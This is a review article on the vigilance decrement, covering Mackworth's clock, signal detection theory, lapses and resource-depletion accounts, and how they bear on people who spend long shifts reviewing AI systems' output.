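# Vigilance decrement: how time on task, breaks and shift length affect people who review AI systems

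## What vigilance is and how its decline was first measured

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare targets as a session of watching or inspecting goes on. Psychologists began to measure it in the 1940s, after radar operators on long patrols missed submarines they should have seen. Researchers have since studied it in factory inspection, air traffic control, long-distance driving, radiology and patient monitoring. People who review AI systems are a newer case. They may spend a working day reading an AI system's answers or approving its proposed actions, nearly all of which may be harmless. If they check less well at the end of the day than at the start, an organisation that tests them only when they are fresh will overstate the protection they give.

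Even before modern AI, people worried that automation would leave them with nothing to do but watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council volume on armoured vehicle crews and similar teams, reports that Sheridan described in 1970 how automatic systems turn an operator from an active controller into a supervisor. Instruments may then do the detecting, but human vigilance matters again when the instruments malfunction or something unusual happens.

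### Events, signals and errors

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. They distinguish it from arousal, alertness and sustained attention, which other writers often treat as the same thing. Arousal is the body's general state of wakefulness, and alertness is the psychological side of that state, a readiness to react to anything. Neither has a particular target. Sustained attention does, but it involves actively processing a broad and changing set of stimuli, whereas vigilance is a low-intensity wait for something infrequent. In their example, driving on a long, straight, empty highway calls for vigilance, while driving in city traffic at rush hour calls for sustained attention. Other researchers see less need for the distinction. *The vigilance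 decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, uses the dictionary sense of "alertly watchful" and treats the meaning as settled.

AI review includes both kinds of task that Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish. Watching a dashboard for an alarm is like driving on an empty highway, while reading a long record of an AI agent's work line by line is closer to driving in city traffic. Findings from the first kind of task may not apply to the second.

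In vigilance experiments, an event is any item that reaches the observer, such as a flash, a tone, a pointer movement or a chatbot's answer. A signal is an event that the observer should report, and every other event is a non-signal. The event rate is the number of events per minute, and prevalence is the share of events that are signals. Suppose a reviewer reads 120 chatbot answers in an hour and 3 of them break a rule. The event rate is 2 per minute and the prevalence is 2.5%. In typical experiments, signals make up 2% to 5% of events, though they may be rarer in real work (Grier et al., 2003).

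Reporting a signal is a hit, failing to report one is a miss, and reporting a non-signal is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of signals that the observer reports, and the miss probability is one minus the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-signals that the observer reports. If the reviewer flags 2 of the 3 bad answers and 6 of the 117 good ones, the hit rate is 67%, the miss probability 33% and the false-alarm rate about 5%.

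### Signal detection theory

The hit rate alone is a poor measure of how well a person can tell good from bad, since a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%. Signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets put forward in 1954, separates the ability to discriminate from the willingness to report. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent urged vigilance researchers to use it.

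The theory assumes that each event gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a signal, and that this amount varies from one event to the next. A plot of how often each amount occurs forms one bell curve for non-signals and another for signals, which lies further to the right because signals give more evidence on average. The curves overlap, meaning that some harmless events look suspicious and some signals look harmless, so no rule the observer adopts can separate signals from non-signals without error.

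Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the strength of evidence that the observer demands before reporting a signal. If k is that cut-off, in standard deviations above the non-signal mean, and both curves are normal with the same spread, then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − k)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Take d′ = 2.0 and k = 1.5. The hit rate is Φ(0.5), or 69%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%.

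At those rates, most reports are false alarms when signals are rare. If 2% of 1,000 events are signals, there are 20 signals and 980 non-signals. This observer catches about 14 of the 20 signals and raises about 65 false alarms, so fewer than one report in five is correct. An observer who finds this tiresome can require more evidence before reporting a signal.

If the hit rate falls from 69% to 50% during a session, d′ may have dropped to 1.5 while k stayed the same, which leaves the false alarm rate at 6.7%. Alternatively, d′ may still be 2.0 while k has risen to 2.0, which lowers the false alarm rate to 2.3%. The miss rate is 50% in both cases, so the false alarm rate is needed to distinguish them. Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which change causes the decline in real sessions.

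The hit rate and the false-alarm rate together determine k and d′. The cut-off k is the value at which the share of non-signals above it equals the false-alarm rate, and d′ is Φ⁻¹(hit rate) + k, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Many papers give the criterion as β instead, which is the height of the signal curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the non-signal curve there. In the worked case β is about 2.7. A higher β, like a higher k at the same sensitivity, means a more cautious observer.

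At the 1961 symposium, one participant reported that observers made more hits and fewer false alarms as they practised from day to day, and suggested that their criterion had become stricter. Broadbent disagreed. A stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, so hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the gap between the signal and noise curves widens.

### The radar problem and Mackworth's clock

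During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay in search of German U-boats. Their radar operators often had to watch a screen continuously through long flights for the small blip that indicated a submarine. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the operators, though highly trained and clearly motivated, missed blips more and more often as the watch went on, and that submarines got past them to attack Allied shipping. The Royal Air Force wanted the problem studied, and Norman Mackworth took it up in 1943. His task was to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators, and it led to the field's founding experiment.

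Mackworth examined the operators' working conditions and then reproduced them in a laboratory, with a simulated display in place of the radar. Shalev describes the apparatus in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A 6-inch pointer, like the hand of a clock, moved in a circle on a plain white surface, covering the same distance every second. On rare occasions it moved twice that distance, and the observer had to report each of these double jumps. The pointer's motion imitated the sweep of a radar trace, and the setting was deliberately monotonous. The observers were British military personnel, according to Noyes's history of research on human supervisory control.

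Sources disagree on how many double jumps there were. Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Both would be right if the 12 signals in each half-hour all fell within a 20-minute span. Signals made up 1% of the pointer's movements by Shalev's figure and about 0.7% by Gizmodo's, both well below the 2% to 5% that later became usual.

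The event rate, by contrast, was very high, at 60 a minute. In a two-hour watch, an observer with the 6.7% false-alarm rate of the worked case would have reported about 480 double jumps that never happened. But observers in vigilance experiments make few false alarms, as Teichner (1972) noted in *Predicting Human Performance III*, a review of 37 studies. Either the signals in these experiments are easy to discriminate when an observer is looking for them, or observers demand a great deal of evidence before reporting a signal, and probably both.

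Some observers kept watch for one hour and some for two, and others did two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. Two versions of the two-hour watch added a second duty. In one, the observer waited for instructions by telephone. In the other, a second board showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and the experimenters warned observers to expect more signals while it was there.

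Detection fell most in the first half hour, by about 10 percent according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, and then declined more gradually over the rest of the two hours. Hemmerich and colleagues describe the same pattern. Observers also took longer to respond to the signals they did detect, according to Noyes. A break after the first half hour fully restored detection. The warning about the danger zone had no effect, and Shalev concludes that making people more explicitly aware of the task's purpose does not relieve the decrement. This should give an organisation some doubt about relying on reminders of how much depends on reviewers to get them through long sessions.

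### How large the decline was

The 10 percent decline is much less dramatic than Shalev suggests in writing that performance "declined drastically" and that the study showed sustained performance over long periods to be beyond human capacity. The figure could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the starting level, but an observer who starts at 85% would end at a similar level either way, 75% or 76.5%. That observer would still catch about three signals in four after two hours, but the misses, which matter most to whoever depends on the watch, would rise from 15 to about 25 in every 100 signals.

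Many later experiments found the same pattern. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the decline the most ubiquitous finding in vigilance studies. It cites a 1974 review, also by Teichner, which found that the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into the session and that at least half of the final loss comes in the first 15 minutes. Under especially demanding conditions, the decline can appear within the first few minutes. Performance therefore generally drops quickly and then nearly levels off, so assuming a steady decline would underestimate the loss in the first half hour and overestimate it in the third hour.

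Teichner himself doubted the underlying experiments. In 1972 he called the decline "more presumed than established" and said that no study in the literature was really acceptable by his own criteria. He objected that most studies gave observers little or no practice. With few exceptions, he said, experimenters had not properly measured how detectable the signal was outside a watch, and observers sometimes did far better during the vigil than at the supposed baseline. He also objected that many studies reported detection in blocks of 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They did so because signals were so rare that a shorter block would have held almost none. Since most of the loss occurs in the first half hour, an average over that half hour already includes much of the loss, and the true drop from the first minute may be larger than the published one.

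But Teichner also found that the loss depended on whether the signal was static, such as a spot of light, or dynamic, so that the eye had to move or adjust. The loss for static signals was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes, while dynamic signals produced larger losses. He assumed that eye fatigue caused the difference, inferring this from the pattern across studies rather than measuring it. Mackworth's pointer, which moved every second, looks like a dynamic signal. If Teichner was right, part of the decline Mackworth measured came from tired eyes, and a reviewer reading still text would have a smaller decline.

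The best compact record of the effect's size in this early period is a set of three curves from different laboratories, which Jerison and Pickett compiled in 1963 and *The vigilance decrement* reproduces. In all three, observers knew where on the display to look, and there were about 30 signals an hour. Detection falls from about 85% to about 75% in the first curve, from about 67% to slightly above 50% over 120 minutes in the second, and from about 72% to slightly above 50% over 80 minutes in the third. The probability of a miss grows by roughly half to three-quarters of its starting value, from 15% to 25% in the first curve and from around 30% to almost 50% in the others.

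The baseline for comparing later evidence is a loss of 10 to 20 percentage points in the hit rate over one to two hours, with simple displays and rare signals. The curves also differ at the start by as much as 18 points, which is about as much as any one of them falls. How detectable the signal is initially matters as much as how long the person has been watching. A figure for time on task (the minutes of continuous work since the session began or since the last break) is therefore of little use without a measured starting point.

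### A pace the observer did not set

The size of the decline also depends on the task. Jerison, and later Warm and Berch, summarised the influences in a formula, P = f(M, S, U, B, C), where performance (P) depends on the sensory modality (M), the salience of the signal (S), the observer's uncertainty about when and where it will appear (U), the background of non-signal events (B) and the complexity of the task (C). Nobody has specified the function, so the formula only lists the factors. Some of their effects are well understood: people detect signals better and more steadily by listening than by looking, and stronger signals slow the decline. A higher event rate lowers detection and usually steepens the decline, even when experimenters hold prevalence constant.

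Complexity is the factor that matters most for reading AI output, but its effect is still unresolved. When Jerison had observers monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his associates used displays with 6 to 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment, and found little or no decline over several hours, although their observers missed many signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues later found that a modest increase in cognitive demand helps but a larger one hurts.

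In nearly all of the classic tasks, the signal was brief and the observer did not set the pace. A double jump was over in a moment, and a person who blinked or glanced at the door missed it, with the next movement due within a second. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection improves as a signal lasts longer, up to about four seconds. Observers can also rest briefly between events that arrive at regular intervals, and when Scerbo and colleagues made the intervals irregular, performance got worse. After reviewing the evidence in 1971, Broadbent even concluded that detections do not decline at all when the signals do not vanish.

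Most review of AI output is self-paced, meaning that the reviewer decides how long each item stays on screen. If a chatbot's answer contains a forbidden instruction, the reviewer can read it twice before moving on. A test using a clock with a moving pointer could not measure whether reviewers reread as readily in the fourth hour as in the first.

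## What declines: sensitivity, willingness to report, or attention itself

Lapses can reduce the hit rate over a session as much as lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion can. A lapse is a moment when the observer is not attending and so reports nothing, whatever appears. In the earlier example, the hit rate of an observer with d′ = 2.0 and a cut-off k of 1.5 drops from 69% to 50%. The table compares the three possible causes of this drop and shows how many false alarms each would leave if 20 of every 1,000 events were signals.

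| What changed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms among 980 non-signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of session) | 69% | 6.7% | 65 |
| d′ falls from 2.0 to 1.5 | 50% | 6.7% | 65 |
| k rises from 1.5 to 2.0 | 50% | 2.3% | 22 |
| The observer lapses on 28% of events | 50% | 4.8% | 47 |

In the last row, the observer attends to 72% of events and judges those exactly as before, so the hit and false alarm rates both fall to 72% of their starting values, or 50% and 4.8%. Anyone who puts these rates into the usual formulas gets k = 1.66 and d′ = 1.66, and would wrongly conclude that the observer had become less sensitive and more cautious.

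Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, when they proposed to study the observer's decision "whether or not to attend to the display". To attend to a screen, a person has to point their head and eyes at it and focus, and they can stop doing any of these. But detection also declines in listening and touch tasks, where the eyes do not matter, so Jerison and Pickett allowed that the mind might wander while the body stays in position. *The vigilance decrement* points out that a period without responses is hard to tell apart from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Most of the early debate, however, was only about criterion and sensitivity.

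### The dispute that began in 1963

Few vigilance researchers had looked closely at false alarms before then. Broadbent admitted that he had neglected them because he trusted a "guessing correction", which assumes that observers who notice nothing sometimes guess that there was a signal. Researchers use the false-alarm rate to estimate how many hits were lucky guesses, then subtract them. When he and Margaret Gregory collected confidence ratings, the ratings fit a criterion that moves during the watch, not the guessing account. In their 1963 paper, on lights and sounds, they concluded that time on task makes observers more cautious. The hit rate did not fall in that study, so they could not tell from it what causes the fall when one occurs.

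In the same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reached the opposite conclusion. They used a clock whose hand moved steadily, with a brief pause as the signal, and most of their conditions produced a substantial number of false alarms. Sensitivity fell as the watch went on, even when observers knew how the signals were distributed. It also fell in forced-choice tests, where the observer must always pick one of the alternatives. Reluctance to report cannot lower scores on such tests, so a change of criterion cannot easily explain this result.

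Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. They showed a flash every 3.5 seconds, made some flashes slightly brighter, and had people answer yes or no to every flash and say whether they were sure. They again found no fall in sensitivity (d′). Their best guess was that sensitivity drops only when a task demands difficult sensory adjustments. *The vigilance decrement* considers this an unlikely explanation of the conflict, because Mackworth and Taylor saw sensitivity fall in versions of their task ranging from easy (d′ of 3.0) to hard (d′ of 1.0), and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

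Jane Mackworth's later experiments did more to explain the conflict. When she used brighter flashes as signals, d′ fell if non-signals came quickly but not if they came slowly. In 1968 she compared her steadily moving clock with the jumping clock from Norman Mackworth's founding experiment, and d′ fell only with the steadily moving one. The decline in his experiment may therefore have had little to do with lost sensitivity.

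A year later, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed observers a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over the session. Observers' criterion for reporting became slightly stricter, especially when signals were rare, but their sensitivity (d′) did not change.

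John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed this literature twice. In 1970, with Kristofferson, he found more than ten studies with no fall in sensitivity (d′), while the clearest evidence for a fall came from one laboratory's work with a steadily moving clock. In 1977 he added about 30 newer applications, roughly half from industry. He concluded that a loss of sensitivity "cannot be taken for granted", whereas a progressively stricter criterion for reporting a signal accounted for at least part of the decline in almost every case and often for all of it. When d′ did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%. For an observer who starts at d′ = 2.0 with a cut-off of 1.5, that drop alone would reduce the hit rate from 69% to 54%.

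### Which tasks cost sensitivity

Raja Parasuraman asked which kinds of task produce the loss of sensitivity. He and Davies had sorted published studies by sense (vision or hearing), number of sources to monitor, event rate and type of discrimination. In a simultaneous discrimination, the event contains everything the observer needs for the judgement, while in a successive discrimination the observer has to compare the event with a standard held in memory. Sensitivity had fallen only in successive tasks with a high event rate (an event at least every 2.5 seconds or so), and not in all of those.

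His 1979 experiments tested the pattern directly. In the simultaneous task, every event was a short burst of noise, and the signal was a 1,000 Hz tone inside the burst. In the successive task, every event was a 1,000 Hz tone, and the signal was a slightly louder tone, so observers had to remember how loud the usual tone was. Events came at 15 or 30 a minute, and one in 15 was a signal at both rates. After practice, observers worked through three 15-minute blocks and rated their confidence on every event. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, which suggests that observers adopted a stricter criterion in each. Sensitivity fell only in the successive task at 30 events a minute.

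The simultaneous task differed from the successive one in two ways: observers didn't have to hold a standard in memory, and they had to pick a tone out of noise. Parasuraman therefore ran a second experiment with pairs of flashing lights. When both lights dimmed together, observers had to compare them with a remembered standard. When only one dimmed, or a small circle appeared in one of them, observers could compare the two lights directly. Again, d′ fell only in the successive task, where both lights dimmed. Memory may still not be the reason. *The vigilance decrement* notes that in successive tasks the signal closely resembles the non-signals, so repeating nearly the same stimulus may weaken the brain's response to the signal.

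A reviewer who compares a chatbot's answer with a policy displayed next to it has something like a simultaneous task, while one who has to remember the policy has a successive task. At two answers a minute, Parasuraman's scheme predicts that neither reviewer will lose sensitivity, although both could become more cautious about reporting problems.

See and colleagues (1995) weakened that prediction. They pooled 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions in which sensitivity was measured. For each condition they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the session by the square root of the mean square error, roughly the scatter that remains after allowing for the average trend. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55. These effects are not changes in d′ and cannot be converted to hit rates without the raw data. A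 few very large effects, one of them near 5, raise the mean, so the median better represents a typical condition. Sensitivity dropped in the great majority of conditions, and See and colleagues concluded that the loss occurs in many more situations than Parasuraman's scheme allowed.

They also separated sensory tasks, in which the signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, which use letters, digits or other symbols. For successive sensory tasks, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest event rate to about 1.0 at 60 events a minute. For simultaneous cognitive tasks, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. For simultaneous sensory and successive cognitive tasks, it shrank modestly as events came faster. Reading text against a remembered policy is a successive cognitive task, so these figures suggest that a slow pace would not protect a reviewer.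 But the slowest tasks in the analysis ran at about five events a minute, and many of the cognitive ones were simple, such as watching a stream of blurred digits for a zero.

### When false alarms are already near zero

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this evidence for lost sensitivity was an artefact. A stricter criterion normally lowers both hits and false alarms. But many modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that observers make almost no false alarms to begin with, so only hits can fall noticeably, and the stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity.

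For example, an observer with d′ = 3.5 and a cut-off of 3.0 might judge 200 non-signals in the first block of a session and 200 in the last. The hit rate starts at 69%. If the cut-off rises to 3.5, the hit rate falls to 50%, as in the earlier case. The expected number of false alarms falls from about a quarter of one to about a twentieth of one, and the most likely count in either block is zero. The researcher sees hits fall while false alarms stay the same, which is the pattern a loss of sensitivity produces.

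To get around this, Thomson and colleagues built a task that provoked false alarms. People saw a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. One group saw only ordinary objects among the other words, while another group also saw lures, which named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers counted all responses, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and grow more cautious. When they compared targets with lures alone, the lure group still grew more cautious but no longer showed a loss of sensitivity.

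Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, objected to both the argument and the experiment. They pointed out that a false-alarm rate near zero distorts estimates of the criterion as well as sensitivity, since both are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates. They also argued that the lures created three kinds of stimulus, where the theory assumes two, and so three possible measures of sensitivity. Participants still had to sit through many neutral words, which on a resource account would wear down their ability to tell targets from lures. The task lasted 12 minutes, and people did it online, with no control over where they were or who was with them. Fraulini and colleagues agreed that criteria shift and that lapses of engagement may contribute, but thought it premature to reject lost sensitivity as a description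 of the decline.

Fraulini and colleagues are right about near-zero rates, but this does not support the older evidence, because if such data cannot establish a change of criterion, they cannot establish a loss of sensitivity either. Their objection to three stimulus categories seems weak, because participants had only one key to press and the distance between lures and targets is one of the three measures they list as legitimate. Their argument about neutral words also implies that the lure comparison should show a loss, and it showed none. Their complaint about the short, uncontrolled online task is stronger, since such a task would miss a loss that needs half an hour to develop.

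Later work on a different task, the ANTI-Vea, supports Thomson and colleagues. *Cognitive load mitigates the executive but not the arousal vigilance decrement* (Luna, Barttfeld and colleagues, 2022) describes the task. Participants watch rows of arrows and look for the 20% of trials in which the central arrow sits slightly too high or too low, while other trials test how quickly they can stop a counter. A large comparison of laboratory and online sessions found a highly significant fall in sensitivity, but only among participants who started with a false-alarm rate near zero.

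That comparison measured sensitivity with A′, a statistic that researchers often prefer to d′ because it supposedly does not depend on the shape of the evidence curves. For a hit rate H and a lower false-alarm rate F,

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

McCarley and colleagues showed by simulation in 2021 that A′ does not deserve this reputation. They held true sensitivity constant and moved only the criterion, and A′ dropped whenever the simulated observer became more cautious or more liberal than an unbiased one. In the table's example, A′ falls from 0.89 to 0.86 when k rises from 1.5 to 2.0 and d′ stays at 2.0. In 2020, Feltmate and colleagues reported a statistically significant loss of sensitivity based on a smaller fall in A′, from 0.905 to 0.886. Fraulini and colleagues stressed that the decline appears with both A′ and d′, but this agreement is weaker evidence of a real loss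 of sensitivity if greater caution can lower both measures. Another measure in the simulations, which adds half a count to each cell before the calculation, performed well when false alarms were rare.

### Separating lapses from the rest

Hit and false-alarm rates are two numbers, and they cannot identify sensitivity, criterion, lapse rate and the tendency to guess during lapses all at once. McCarley and Yamani's solution, published in 2021, was to vary the strength of the stimulus from trial to trial and plot the share of "yes" responses against it. The result is an S-shaped line known as a psychometric curve. In the form that Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, use,

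P(yes) = (1 − L) × Φ((x − k) / s) + L × g

where x is the strength of the stimulus, k the cut-off on the same scale, s the noise in the observer's judgement, L the lapse rate and g the chance of answering "yes" during a lapse. (This version allows a lapsing observer to press the key without having taken in the stimulus.) A stricter criterion slides the curve to the right, and lost sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, since an inattentive person misses even the strongest signal.

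Obvious signals are therefore the most informative about lapses. Suppose the observer in the table has d′ = 4.0 for some blatant signals and catches 99% of them at the start. The observer still catches 93% if sensitivity drops by a quarter and 98% with the stricter cut-off of 2.0, but only 72% if the observer lapses on 28% of events.

McCarley and Yamani compared early and late curves from 99 young adults and found evidence that sensitivity, criterion and lapse rate all changed. Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied the method to ANTI-Vea data from 553 people and found robust changes in criterion and lapse rate, but not in sensitivity. Lapses therefore accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity in earlier analyses of these data.

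Later studies mostly agree with the reanalysis. In an online task, Gyles (2023), *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, found changes in all three measures. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses. The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports the toughest test. Its 356 participants judged the distance between two small probes in flickering noise, at 40 trials a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but their model comparison gave decisive evidence against such a loss. They also traced an earlier study's apparent loss to a wrongly specified model. Hemmerich and colleagues likewise conclude that only the criterion and lapses have held up under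 this method.

This is strong evidence, but most of it comes from one circle of researchers and from short sessions. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, for instance, compared the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute vigil. Sensitivity could still decline after an hour, and these tasks were too short to detect that.

The same study is the closest in this group to the work of a person who reviews an AI system's output, because the numbers were easy to see but hard to judge. Participants imagined that they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers representing activity on four servers, and had to decide whether the set as a whole looked malicious. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, with a standard deviation of 20, so one number alone was not enough to decide. One set in five was malicious. Across the 180 people in the analysis, the hit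 rate fell by about one percentage point from the first four minutes to the last, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change.

By the model's estimates, lapses increased from about 5% to 7% of trials, and people became less likely to press the key during a lapse, which together imply that the chance of missing an event because of a lapse rose from about 1.5% to about 3%. The cut-off did not move, and people's judgements became less noisy, perhaps because they were getting better at the task. The drop in noise would have offset some of the harm from lapses. A real rise in lapses can therefore have little effect on misses, at least over 12 minutes with signals this common.

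Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, recommend a task in which observers watch a stream of images, 90% shown for 800 milliseconds and 10% for 1,120, and respond only to the longer ones. Detection drops within three minutes, so a researcher can induce the decline several times in one sitting and collect more data. Observers have made few false alarms on the task so far, and Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest raising the number by changing prevalence, instructions or rewards. They concede that rare targets give only a coarse picture of how performance changes from minute to minute.

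Their laboratory has since run two versions, with conflicting results. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people responded only to the longer images, which made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the stream. The criterion became stricter and d′ fell, by about six times its standard error. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), participants had to call every image short or long. The criterion again became stricter, but d′ did not measurably change. Participants also left more images unanswered as time went on, though these omissions did not cause the change in criterion.

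Requiring an answer to every image may explain the difference. When no response counts as "no", a lapse is scored the same as a considered rejection, and lapses then produce a false drop in d′ like the one in the table. But the 2026 version also showed each image for about twice as long, which cut the pace from roughly 70 images a minute to 36, and Parasuraman's results suggest that the slower pace alone would lead to a smaller loss of sensitivity. Both reports are conference posters. An experiment that changed only the response rule would show which explanation is right.

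### What each cause calls for

An organisation that wants to know why its reviewers miss more late in a shift can measure the hit rate with seeded items, which are known test problems placed among real ones, and count false alarms by having a second person recheck flagged items. Some of the seeded items should be blatant, because misses on those point to lapses. One reviewer's figures will rarely be enough. In the table, lapses reduce false alarms from 65 to 47 among 980 non-signals, a difference that chance could produce fairly often, and 20 signals are too few to measure a hit rate precisely. Pooling data from the same hour of the shift across many reviewers would help.

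If sensitivity has fallen, asking reviewers to flag more catches more problems but adds many false alarms. With d′ at 1.5, the observer in the table can get back to a 69% hit rate only by lowering the cut-off to 1.0, which raises the false alarms from 65 to about 155. It is better to change the task by slowing the pace, showing the policy on screen beside the item, or using a display that makes problems stand out more.

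When reviewers' criterion has become stricter, instructions, rewards and their beliefs about how common problems are can shift it. Returning the cut-off from 2.0 to 1.5 recovers about 4 of the 20 signals but adds some 43 false alarms, which is worthwhile if each miss is serious and rechecking a flag takes a minute. Feedback can also help. In an 18-minute experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people who received feedback kept up their hit rate better and became less cautious than a control group. Their measured sensitivity also fell less, by 0.40 standardised units against 1.09 in the control group. Since lapses in attention can look like lost sensitivity in such data, the feedback may have been keeping people attentive.

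Breaks or a second reader are the right response to lapses. If two reviewers each lapse independently on 28% of items, both lapse on the same item only about 8% of the time. A second reader helps less with subtle problems, because a problem that is subtle for one reader is likely to be subtle for the other. When reviewers must decide on every item before it times out, as in the 2026 experiment, lapses show up as missing decisions. In self-paced review, items don't time out, and an inattentive reviewer can still click "approve", which leaves the same record as a careful decision.

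## Why detection declines: depletion, underload and accounts that join them

As a session goes on, observers demand more evidence before they report a signal, and they lapse more often. Some psychologists think this happens because watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental capacity. Others think watching is so monotonous that attention drifts. If the first explanation is right, an organisation should make its reviewers' work slower and simpler to reduce fatigue, but if the second is right, it should make the work more varied and demanding to reduce boredom.

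Both explanations are less precise than they sound. *The vigilance decrement* recounts that Frankmann and Adams reviewed the first theories of vigilance in 1962 and complained of a "casualness of formulation" that made them hard to test. Researchers were still making the same complaint in 2025.

### Resource depletion

Parasuraman and Davies developed the resource-depletion account in the 1970s, and Joel Warm's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati tested it intensively. On this account, people have a limited capacity for processing information. Judging an event uses some of that capacity, which takes time to recover. If events arrive too fast, less capacity is left for each later event, and the observer misses more signals.

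Invented numbers can show how event rate and memory load together might deplete capacity. Suppose an observer recovers 20 units of capacity a minute. Judging an event uses half a unit when everything needed for the judgement is on display, and a full unit when the observer must also hold a standard in memory. At 15 events a minute the two tasks use 7.5 and 15 units, and at 30 events a minute they use 15 and 30. Only the memory task at the faster pace uses more than the observer recovers, and this was the only condition in which Parasuraman's listeners lost sensitivity in 1979. But these numbers imply that capacity falls steadily, whereas real performance drops early and then levels off. To produce that curve, recovery would have to speed up as capacity runs down, or observers would have to start using less on each event.

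Warm's laboratory looked for signs of the resource in blood flow to the brain. Active brain tissue produces carbon dioxide, which widens the vessels supplying the tissue and speeds up the flow. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes five studies, most of which used a small ultrasound device in a headband to measure how fast blood moves through a large artery on each side of the brain. The device tracks quick changes in flow and lets people move about, but it cannot show which part of a hemisphere is active.

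In the earliest of these studies, from 1998, observers judged pairs of lines for 30 minutes. In the simultaneous version, the signal was a pair with one line 2 mm taller than the other. In the successive version, both lines were 3 mm taller than usual, so observers had to remember the usual height. Pilot tests had matched the two versions for difficulty when people were alert. Detection and blood flow declined together, and flow was higher in the successive version, as the depletion account predicts if that version demands more. Blood flow held steady in a control group that looked at the same display with nothing to detect, so sitting in front of a screen for half an hour does not explain the drop.

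In another study, observers spent 40 minutes watching a simulated air traffic display for planes on a collision course. Three groups heard a recorded voice say "look" when a collision course was due within ten seconds. The warnings were right 100%, 80% or 40% of the time, depending on the group, and a fourth group had none. Detection held steady only in the group with perfect warnings, and it ended lowest in the group with none. Warm and colleagues attribute this to people saving capacity between warnings when they can trust them, because they need to look only when they hear one. The groups' final blood flow in the right hemisphere followed the same order as their detection, but only when the planes were faint. When the planes were easy to see, blood flow fell over time and the warnings made no difference. Warm and colleagues suggest that easy signals do not challenge the brain enough to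 produce a measurable difference. The detection results would also fit an underload account, since a voice saying "look" brings a wandering mind back to the task.

Results from a 12-minute task are harder to reconcile with depletion. Letters appeared for 40 milliseconds each at almost one a second, and observers responded to every O while ignoring D and a backwards D. Detection declined, but blood flow and blood oxygen stayed level. Warm and colleagues think these measures may need longer than 12 minutes to fall. If so, the measures do not track whatever causes the early losses, which are the steepest part of the decline. Blood flow could also fall because people try less hard, since less effort needs less blood. The passive control groups cannot rule this out, because they had no effort to reduce.

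### Hard work, according to the people who do it

Observers do describe the work as hard. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had 64 students act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. A part, drawn as a large dot between two small ones, flashed up every three seconds, and one part in 20 was damaged, with a small dot too far from the centre. Half of the students then rated their workload on a standard scale from 0 to 100. Their average was towards the top of the scale, while a separate group who sorted playing cards by suit gave ratings towards the bottom. The other half of the students filled in a stress questionnaire before and after the task, and reported more distress and less engagement than the questionnaire's norms. Their worries about how well they were doing rose from 0.20 standard deviations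 below the norm before the task to 0.56 above it afterwards.

These ratings refute the old view that watching is tedious but undemanding. They are weaker evidence that mental resources ran out. The card sorters worked for four minutes and the inspectors for 50, so the comparison can't separate how hard the work was from how long it lasted. A dull task can also feel like hard work because people have to force themselves to keep at it, as would be expected under the opposing accounts.

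### Second tasks, motivation and the missing definition

If detection declines because a limited capacity runs out, a second task should make it decline faster. Several experiments found this. Head and Helton, for example, reported in 2014 that people sustained attention less well when they also had a memory task. Other experiments found that a second task made no difference or even helped. Stearman and Durso pooled four of their own experiments in 2016 and found that detection did not get worse when people did two tasks at once, but did when the instructions were complicated.

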